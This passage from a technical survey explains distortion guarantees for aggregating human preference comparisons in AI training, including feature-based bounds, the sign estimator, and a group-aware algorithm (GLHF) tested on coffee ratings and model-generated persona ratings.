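An example explains the last row. Suppose everyone is at distance 1 from one response and at distance 10 from 100 others. At θ = 2, each bad response is a hundredth as likely as the good one to come first, but there are a hundred of them, so half of all first choices are bad. The average distance of a first choice is therefore 5.5 times the minimum.

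Copeland and Borda therefore look better under noise, and rules that depend on people's first choices look worse, in both distance and utility models. Developers collect comparisons from people who make errors, so the column for exact rankings is a poor guide to choosing a rule.

### Utilities from known features

A bound that grows with m, the number of possible responses, is of little use for language models, because m is practically unlimited. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) replaces m with the number of features, d. It represents each response as a list of d non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and each person's weights in the same way. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features.

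For example, the features might be detail, brevity and safety, with the guide at (0.7, 0, 0.3) and the note at (0, 0.9, 0.1). An owner with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) values the guide at 0.59 and the note at 0.10. People again submit exact rankings, and each person's weights must be a mixture of the responses' feature lists, which ensures that everyone can find a response they like.

If the developer knows the features, a randomised rule can guarantee a factor of 2√d. It works like the rule of Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, with committees of √d responses, but replaces the uniformly random response with a mixture whose average features are as even as possible. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik prove that this mixture is worth at least 1/d on average, just as a uniform choice is worth 1/m when utilities sum to 1. The rest of the proof is the same as for the original rule.

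They also give a deterministic rule with a factor of order d³. For each feature, it keeps the response with the most of that feature, then picks the kept response that is the favourite of the most people. Each person gives at least one feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the response kept for that feature has at least 1/d of it, so each person's favourite among the kept responses is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the people, so its average utility is at least 1/d³.

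No randomised rule can guarantee distortion below order √d, and no deterministic rule below order d², because the classical setting is a special case. When each of d responses consists of a single feature, a person's weights are their utilities for the responses and sum to 1. If the developer doesn't know the features, the best known guarantee for a randomised rule is of order d.

The linear model still allows some loss here because people rank a fixed list, and many different weights may fit the same ranking. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues needed only one comparison per person to find the best response, but the developer in their setting could compare responses that differ in any chosen direction, and so could measure the average weights.

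An important advantage for text is that adding a paraphrase with the same features changes neither d nor the set of weights that fit the rankings. The same addition raises any bound that depends on m.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, stress that utility needs to be linear only in the chosen features, so a developer can represent more complicated tastes by adding features. However, each added feature weakens the guarantee. The distortion bound rises from 3.5 with three features to 128 with 4,096, a plausible size for a language model's internal representation. With one feature per response, the model can represent any utilities that sum to 1, but then d equals m and the bound is no better than before.

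The requirement that features be non-negative and sum to 1 is more artificial, since the internal representations of language models do not naturally satisfy it. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik had to impose it on their film-rating data. In their experiments on film ratings and an abortion opinion survey, the worst-case loss for the observed rankings fell as they used more features, even though the theoretical lower bound rises with the number of features. The worst cases that give the √d bound may therefore be rare, but the tests were small, covering only 25 films and five opinion statements.

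### Symmetric tastes and the sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) returns to one noisy comparison per person. It does not limit utilities to a fixed range, but it assumes that the population is symmetric about its average, meaning that any pattern of deviation from the average utilities is as common as its exact opposite. The mixed logit model with normally distributed tastes, a standard tool in economics, satisfies this assumption.

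Under this assumption, a response with a higher average utility always wins a majority, as it does in the model of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, where utilities are normally distributed. Let t be the difference in average utility between x and y, and let e be the amount by which a random person's own difference departs from t. The win rate is

p(x ≻ y) = E[σ(β(t + e))].

If t = 0, positive and negative values of e cancel, so the win rate is 1/2. The win rate rises with t, so it is above 1/2 exactly when x has the higher average. The owners and renters in the first tap example violate the assumption, because a few people strongly prefer the guide and many weakly prefer the note.

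(As Aouad and colleagues write it, the assumption is that each response's utilities are symmetric on their own. Their proof needs more, namely that differences between responses are symmetric too. If the three groups in the earlier majority cycle were equally large, each response's utilities would be 0, 0.5 and 1, which is symmetric, and all the averages would be 0.5. The plumber would still beat the guide with 61% of picks at β = ln 99.)

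Without a KL budget, a maximal lottery would also find the best response in such a population. The sign estimator is useful because developers cannot measure a win rate for every pair, and have to fit a reward that generalises from some pairs to others. It chooses the reward function r that maximises

E[(2Y − 1) · sign(r(x) − r(y))],

where Y is 1 if the annotator picks x and 0 otherwise. In other words, it maximises the share of comparisons in which the reward ranks the chosen response higher. Ordinary RLHF also considers how large the difference in reward is, and Aouad and colleagues show that this biases it even in symmetric populations.

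If utilities are linear and feature differences follow a normal distribution, the reward that RLHF learns is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of responses, where p is that person's chance of picking the first response. Someone whose choices are all 99% predictable gets a weight of 0.0099, while someone whose choices are all 60% predictable gets 0.24, so each unit of the second person's utility counts about 24 times as much.

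The sign estimator does not solve the problem of a minority with strong preferences. In one example from the paper, 70% of users prefer one option by a margin of 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a margin of M. RLHF chooses the majority's option however large M is, and so does the sign estimator, because it follows the majority when there is only one pair.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method, without enforcing symmetry, on simulated users calibrated to real people. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° with RLHF to 41°, and disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8% of comparisons. This is a useful gain from changing one loss function, but 41° is still a large error. In theory, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For the best previous methods that handle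 equally general populations, the error shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data.

Symmetry is plausible for some matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be, if preferences spread evenly around a middle. It is much less plausible when a few people badly need a particular answer and most have no use for it. One comparison per person often won't show which case applies. The owners and renters, for example, produced the same win rates as a perfectly symmetric population in which everybody agreed. A majority cycle would disprove symmetry, but symmetry can also fail without one.

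### Why a smaller number is not a better guarantee

| What each person reports | Noise | Assumption about utilities | Best known guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Logistic | Between 0 and 1 | D(β), or 2.34 at β = ln 99 |
| One comparison | Logistic | Symmetric about the average | 1 |
| Full ranking | None | Sum to 1 | Order √m; order m² without randomising |
| Full ranking | None | Weighted sums of d known features | Order √d; order d³ without randomising |
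| Full ranking | None | Negated distances | 2.1248; 3 without randomising |
| Full ranking | Depends on the ratio of distances, with θ = 2 | Negated distances | At most 2 |

The bounds 2.1248 and 2.34 aren't directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of costs and the second a ratio of utilities. The two ratios can differ widely for the same people and the same choice. In the earlier example with one guide and ten notes, giving a note instead of the guide loses a factor of 2.30 in utility. If we define a response's cost as 1 minus its utility, the costs satisfy the triangle inequality and the guide is still the best response, but the loss is only a factor of 0.919/0.813, or 1.13. When everyone is nearly satisfied, the cost ratio is the larger one. For example, two responses with average utilities of 0.99 and 0.97 differ by a factor of 1.02 in utility and 3 in cost.

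Each bound also covers a different set of populations. The guarantee of 1 in the second row is the smallest in the table, but it does not cover the lopsided populations that make D(β) unavoidable. The formulas also depend on different quantities, since √m grows with the number of responses and D(β) grows as the noise falls.

Two comparisons isolate the effect of replacing exact choices with noisy ones, because no other assumption changes. For utilities that sum to 1, noisy choices lowered the best deterministic distortion guarantee for twelve responses from at least 31 to at most 4.69. For distances, they lowered Copeland's distortion from 5 to at most 2.

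## Policies that know which groups a user belongs to

So far, every user has received the same policy. A chat service with user accounts can do better because it often has a user's settings, saved preferences or earlier conversations, and can use them to answer the same prompt differently for different people. Brodkey and colleagues study how much this helps when each annotator still makes only one comparison.

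A policy that recognises types of user can do much better than a fixed policy, which treats all users alike. In the earlier example with two equally common types who want different responses, every fixed policy achieves an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that recognises the types achieves 1. Its distortion relative to the best fixed policy is therefore 1/2.

In the first tap example, a system that is told whether each user owns their home can give owners the guide and renters the note. The average utility is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed policy, so the distortion is 0.625. At β = 4, one comparison per person is enough to find this policy, because owners choose the guide over the note in 98% of comparisons and renters choose the note in 69%.

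### Overlapping groups

If no groups overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each one separately. But most people belong to several groups at once. Here is another population for the dripping tap, with two groups (owners and people over 60) and three equally common kinds of user:

| | Guide | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to younger owners | 0 | 0.2 |
| Utility to older owners | 0.8 | 0 |
| Utility to older renters | 0 | 1 |
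| Average among owners | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average among older people | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At β = 4, the guide wins 64% of comparisons among owners, while the plumber wins 51% among older people. Separate runs of NLHF would therefore give owners the guide and older people the plumber. Older owners are in both groups but can receive only one policy. If they get the plumber, the owners' average utility falls to 0, because the younger owners can't use the guide and the older owners don't want the plumber. Tossing a coin for the older owners gives owners an average of 0.2, half of what the best fixed policy would give them. Giving older owners the guide works for both groups, with an average of 0.4 for owners and 0.9 for older people.

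A developer could find that answer by learning a separate policy for every combination of memberships, but K groups can have up to 2^K combinations. With 20 groups that is about a million, so a million annotators would supply roughly one comparison per combination.

Brodkey and colleagues instead look for a single policy that no fixed policy beats by much in any group. They measure this with exploitability. For a random member of group k,

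Expl_k(π) = max over fixed policies q within the KL budget of [ P(q's response wins) − P(π's response wins) ].

If older owners get the plumber, exploitability among owners is 0.46, because always giving the guide would do much better. If they get the guide, exploitability is 0 among owners and −0.46 among older people. A negative value means the policy beats every fixed policy in that group, which it can do by giving different members different responses.

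The linearisation lemma, the inequality behind NLHF's guarantee, also holds within a group. If exploitability in group k is at most ε, the group's average utility is at least 1/D(β) times that of its own best fixed policy, minus 2ε/β.

### How one comparison updates several groups

The algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues propose, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a "specialist" for each group, consisting of a policy and a weight. The idea comes from research on "sleeping experts", which *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes as experts that are available only in some rounds and face evaluation only on those rounds. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) applied them to overlapping groups, with some experts acting only on members of one group. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) made the approach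 cheaper by avoiding a separate expert for every pairing of a group with a possible predictor. GLHF uses the same architecture to learn policies from comparisons:

1. Every specialist starts with the reference policy, and all weights are equal.
2. When an annotator arrives, the algorithm averages the policies of the specialists for that person's groups. Each specialist counts in proportion to its weight times a learning rate α. The result is the current policy for that person, and it stays within the KL budget because the set of allowed policies is convex.
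3. The annotator compares two responses. If a wins and b loses, a gets a score of π(b)/(Rρ) and b gets −π(a)/(Rρ), where π is the current policy, ρ is the probability of drawing that pair and R is a constant that keeps scores between −1 and 1. All other responses score zero.
4. For each of the person's groups, the algorithm computes the specialist's average score r under its own policy, and multiplies its weight by 1 + αr.
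5. The same specialists then multiply each response's probability by e^(η · score), where η is a second learning rate, and rescale. If this exceeds the KL budget, the algorithm moves the policy back to the nearest one within it.
6. Specialists for other groups do not change.

Suppose the owners' specialist gives the guide 60% of the time and the older people's specialist 20%, with equal weights and learning rates. An older owner's current policy then gives the guide 40% of the time. An older owner compares the two responses and picks the guide. With only two responses, R and ρ both equal 1, so the guide scores 0.6 and the plumber −0.4. The owners' specialist averages 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the older people's specialist averages −0.20. If both learning rates are 0.1, the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.51 and 0.49, and the specialists now give the guide 62.4% and 21.6% of the time.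 The next older owner would get the guide 42.4% of the time. (The learning rates fall as scores accumulate, and each time they do, the algorithm pulls weights and policies slightly back towards their starting values. The example leaves this out.)

Within a group, a fixed policy's advantage over the current policy can be split into its advantage over the group's specialist and the specialist's advantage over the current policy. The method works because Step 5 limits the first part by moving the specialist towards responses that win, and Step 4 limits the second. Scores average exactly zero under the current policy, so when one specialist gains weight, others lose it, and the total stays nearly constant. A specialist therefore can't keep beating the current policy, because its weight would have to grow without limit. As its weight rises, the current policy becomes more like it.

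The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds. To answer a user, the system can pick a round at random and use that round's specialists. This requires saving every round, which is easy with a short list of responses but would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Self-play has the same problem when only the average of its policies converges.

GLHF doesn't require β or the group sizes as inputs. However, the developer has to name the groups before training, and the system needs data on each person's memberships during both training and use.

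### Passive and active choice of pairs

Brodkey and colleagues analyse two ways of choosing the pair of responses an annotator sees. Passive sampling draws every pair with equal probability. Active sampling draws one response from the annotator's current policy and the other at random from the remaining responses.

Passive sampling wastes many comparisons. Suppose there are 100 responses and the current policy nearly always gives one of them. The comparisons that matter test whether another response beats that one, but only 2% of random pairs include it, compared with nearly every pair under active sampling. For the same error, the number of annotators in the bound is proportional to m − 1 under active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 under passive sampling, so with 100 responses active sampling needs a fiftieth as many. Active sampling speeds up learning but cannot improve on the limit of D(β), since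 the single-comparison lower bound also covers adaptive choices.

### What each group is guaranteed

Let T be the number of annotators and p_k the share of the population in group k. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group satisfies

Expl_k ≤ 8√(RH/(T·p_k)) + 8RH/(T·p_k)

at the same time. R is m − 1 for active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 for passive sampling. H is the KL budget plus terms that grow with log K, log(1/δ) and, very slowly, T.

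With ten groups, eleven responses, no KL budget and ten million annotators choosing actively at β = ln 99, a group with 10% of the population is guaranteed 1/D(β) of its benchmark, minus 0.04, at 95% confidence. For a group with 1% of the population, the subtracted term is 0.13. Halving a group's size doubles the number of annotators needed for the same error. Going from ten groups to a thousand, with the group's size unchanged, multiplies that number by only about 1.7.

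As T grows, the error vanishes and every group attains D(β) against its own best fixed policy. This helps with a weakness of NLHF, which can leave a 49% minority with nothing. GLHF's guarantee covers that minority if the system can identify it and the developer has named it as a group.

Ramesh and co-authors propose an alternative, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimises the training loss of the group with the largest loss. Brodkey and colleagues point out that this may leave other groups far from their own best policies. For example, if one group's choices are very noisy, its loss will be high whatever the policy.

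A policy's distortion can be higher for the whole population than for any group. Suppose everyone in the three-way example valued the guide at 1 and the plumber at 0, and a policy gave the guide only to older owners. Owners and older people would each have an average utility of 1/2, so each group's distortion would be 2. The population average would be 1/3, for a distortion of 3, because the older owners, who get the guide, count towards both groups. The simplest remedy is to add the whole population as a group. If the groups cover the population without overlapping, a bound that holds for all of them also holds for the population.

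### How much the groups reveal

If group membership is unrelated to what people want, every group has the same mix of tastes as the population. Averaging a policy over the members of a group then gives a fixed policy with the same average utility. The indistinguishable populations used to prove the lower bound therefore rule out a distortion guarantee better than D(β) for any group.

Even weak information can break a tie, though. In the eleven-response example at β = ln 99, 18.7% of people are owners, the guide ties with each of the ten notes, and the safest fixed policy has an average utility of 0.091. Suppose half of all users have a garden, and 30% of those users are owners, compared with 7.4% of the rest. The guide then wins 57% of its comparisons with a note among people with gardens and 43% among the others. Running NLHF separately on each half gives the guide to people with gardens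 and notes to the others, for an average utility of 0.196, slightly better than the best fixed policy's 0.187. In a different population, the guide and the notes could still nearly tie within each half, and the worst case would apply again.

The guarantee improves when members of a group agree with each other, because the earlier additive bound, (D(β) − 1) · R, also applies within a group. For group k, R_k is the average utility that members would get from their own favourite responses, minus the average utility of the group's best fixed policy. To derive the bound, draw x from GLHF's policy and y from that best fixed policy, and let u* be a person's highest utility for any response. The lemma holds for any two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can be applied to how far each response falls short of the favourite:

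σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β[ L(u* − u(y)) − ℓ(u* − u(x)) ],

where L and ℓ are again the two slopes whose ratio is D(β). Now average over the group. The shortfall of y averages R_k, and that of x averages R_k plus the group's loss relative to its best fixed policy. If exploitability is at most ε, the left side averages at least −ε/2. Rearranging gives

loss ≤ (D(β) − 1) · R_k + ε/(2βℓ).

Suppose 95% of a group value the guide at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 5% value only the note, also at 1. Then R_k is 0.05, and at β = ln 99 the loss is at most 0.067 once there are enough annotators. The group's distortion is therefore at most 1.08, compared with the general limit of 2.34.

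Because R_k includes the loss caused by the KL budget, the bound can overstate the distortion. With four responses and a uniform reference policy, no policy within a KL budget of 0.5 can give any one response more than 73% of the time. For a group whose members all value the same response at 1 and the rest at 0, the bound at β = ln 99 allows a distortion of about 2.0, although GLHF would match the group's best fixed policy in the limit.

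### Ratings of four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF in the coffee simulations mentioned earlier, which use ratings from a public tasting. According to Maven Analytics' *Great American Coffee Taste Test*, the company Cometeer shipped 5,000 kits of four coffees across the US in 2023, and people tasted them blind at home during a YouTube livestream. Brodkey and colleagues used the 3,744 people who rated all four coffees, and rescaled their ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 as utilities. They set aside 375 of these people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369.

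The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included three groups whose preferences ran against the population's.

In each run, the algorithms trained on one simulated comparison from each of about 3,000 people and never saw the ratings. In the main experiment β was infinite, so people always picked the coffee they had rated higher and ties were random. The policies had a KL budget of 0.5 around a uniform choice among the coffees. Brodkey and colleagues then used the ratings of the remaining tenth of people to compare each group's average utility with that of its best fixed policy within the same budget. They repeated this over 100 splits of the data, with 50 runs on each, and averaged the distortion of the worst-served group in each run. The second study, described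 below, used the same procedure:

| Mean worst-group distortion | GLHF | GLHF without groups | NLHF | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffees, β = ∞ | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Coffees, β = 4 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Written answers, β = ∞ | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.74 |
| Written answers, β = 4 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

GLHF without groups is the same algorithm with everyone in a single group. It did little better than NLHF, so most of GLHF's gain over NLHF comes from the group information. The gap between GLHF and NLHF on the coffees was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25.

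GLHF and NLHF barely differed for the population as a whole, with distortions of 0.992 and 1.005. Knowing the groups hardly raised average utility and mostly changed who received it. When Brodkey and colleagues allowed NLHF a larger KL budget, its results improved for the whole population but worsened for older drinkers, women and people with little expertise. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 as its budget grew.

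These numbers do not test the theorem. At infinite β, D(β) is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. At finite β the bound is finite, but 3,000 comparisons are far too few to make it informative. For the smallest coffee group, the bound on exploitability is about 2.5, although exploitability can never exceed 1. GLHF performs much better on these data than the theorem guarantees.

The experiments also omit an obvious comparison with running NLHF separately on each combination of group memberships, perhaps merging the rarest. The five groups besides the universal one create at most 32 combinations, or about 95 training comparisons per combination on average. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show an advantage over other methods that use group information.

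### Ratings from a language model

In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four were correct and varied in technical detail and style, and two were wrong. Each prompt gave the model one of sixteen personas, which combined two levels each of age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The model rated every answer 104 times per persona, each time in a separate request. Brodkey and colleagues then formed 1,664 artificial respondents by randomly combining one rating of each answer. They set aside 167 of these respondents to choose five groups by a fixed rule that favoured groups whose preferences differed from the average.

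GLHF's advantage over NLHF was larger here, with a worst-group distortion of 1.07 against 1.36. A uniform choice did badly, partly because it gave a wrong answer a third of the time. Active sampling lowered GLHF's worst-group distortion slightly in both studies, from 1.09 to 1.08 for the coffees and from 1.10 to 1.07 for the written answers. For the written answers, it matched the final result of passive sampling after about half as many comparisons. The experiments had only four or six options, so they could not show the much larger reduction in comparisons that the theory predicts for long lists.

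The written-answer study makes group information look more useful than it would be with real people. Three of the four persona attributes also define the groups, so the group labels given to GLHF capture most of the variation that the prompts created. The fourth attribute, age, hardly affected which answers the model preferred. Differences between respondents with the same persona are random variation in the model's ratings.

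Personas can also misrepresent the people they describe. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight language models with human annotators on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt tended to move a model's ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people compare four language models and asked GPT-4o to play each person. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models fairly well. But even when GPT-4o was given a person's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, whereas people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

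### What real systems can observe

How much GLHF would help real users depends on how well the available facts about them predict what they want. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 language models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Age is therefore somewhat useful for predicting preferences.

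Demographic facts often predict individual judgements poorly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that grouping people by a single demographic attribute did not significantly improve prediction, except on one set of opinion questions. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models usually predicted annotators' judgements better when they had learned from the same person's earlier answers than when they had only demographic facts. GLHF also allows groups based on past choices, such as users who have often asked for shorter answers, but a developer who builds such groups is no longer relying on one comparison per person.

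Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests that even individual data may add only a little to average satisfaction. Fine-tuning on everyone's preferences raised ratings by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and learning from each person's own earlier ratings added another 1.5. Putting facts about the user in the prompt lowered ratings by 3.6 points compared with the generic model, largely because the responses were shorter. The 1.5-point gain is small, like the population-wide gain in the coffee study, but it doesn't show how much individual tuning would help groups that the pooled model serves badly.

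The list of responses sets a further limit, because each group's benchmark is the best policy over that list. Everyone in the coffee study chose among the same four drinks, but a developer must choose which of countless possible texts to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that preferences varied widely within each of five countries, while language models' responses varied much less. When the researchers sampled four responses to an everyday prompt, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. If the list lacks such a response, GLHF could match every group's benchmark and still give some users nothing they wanted. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional response to 60%.
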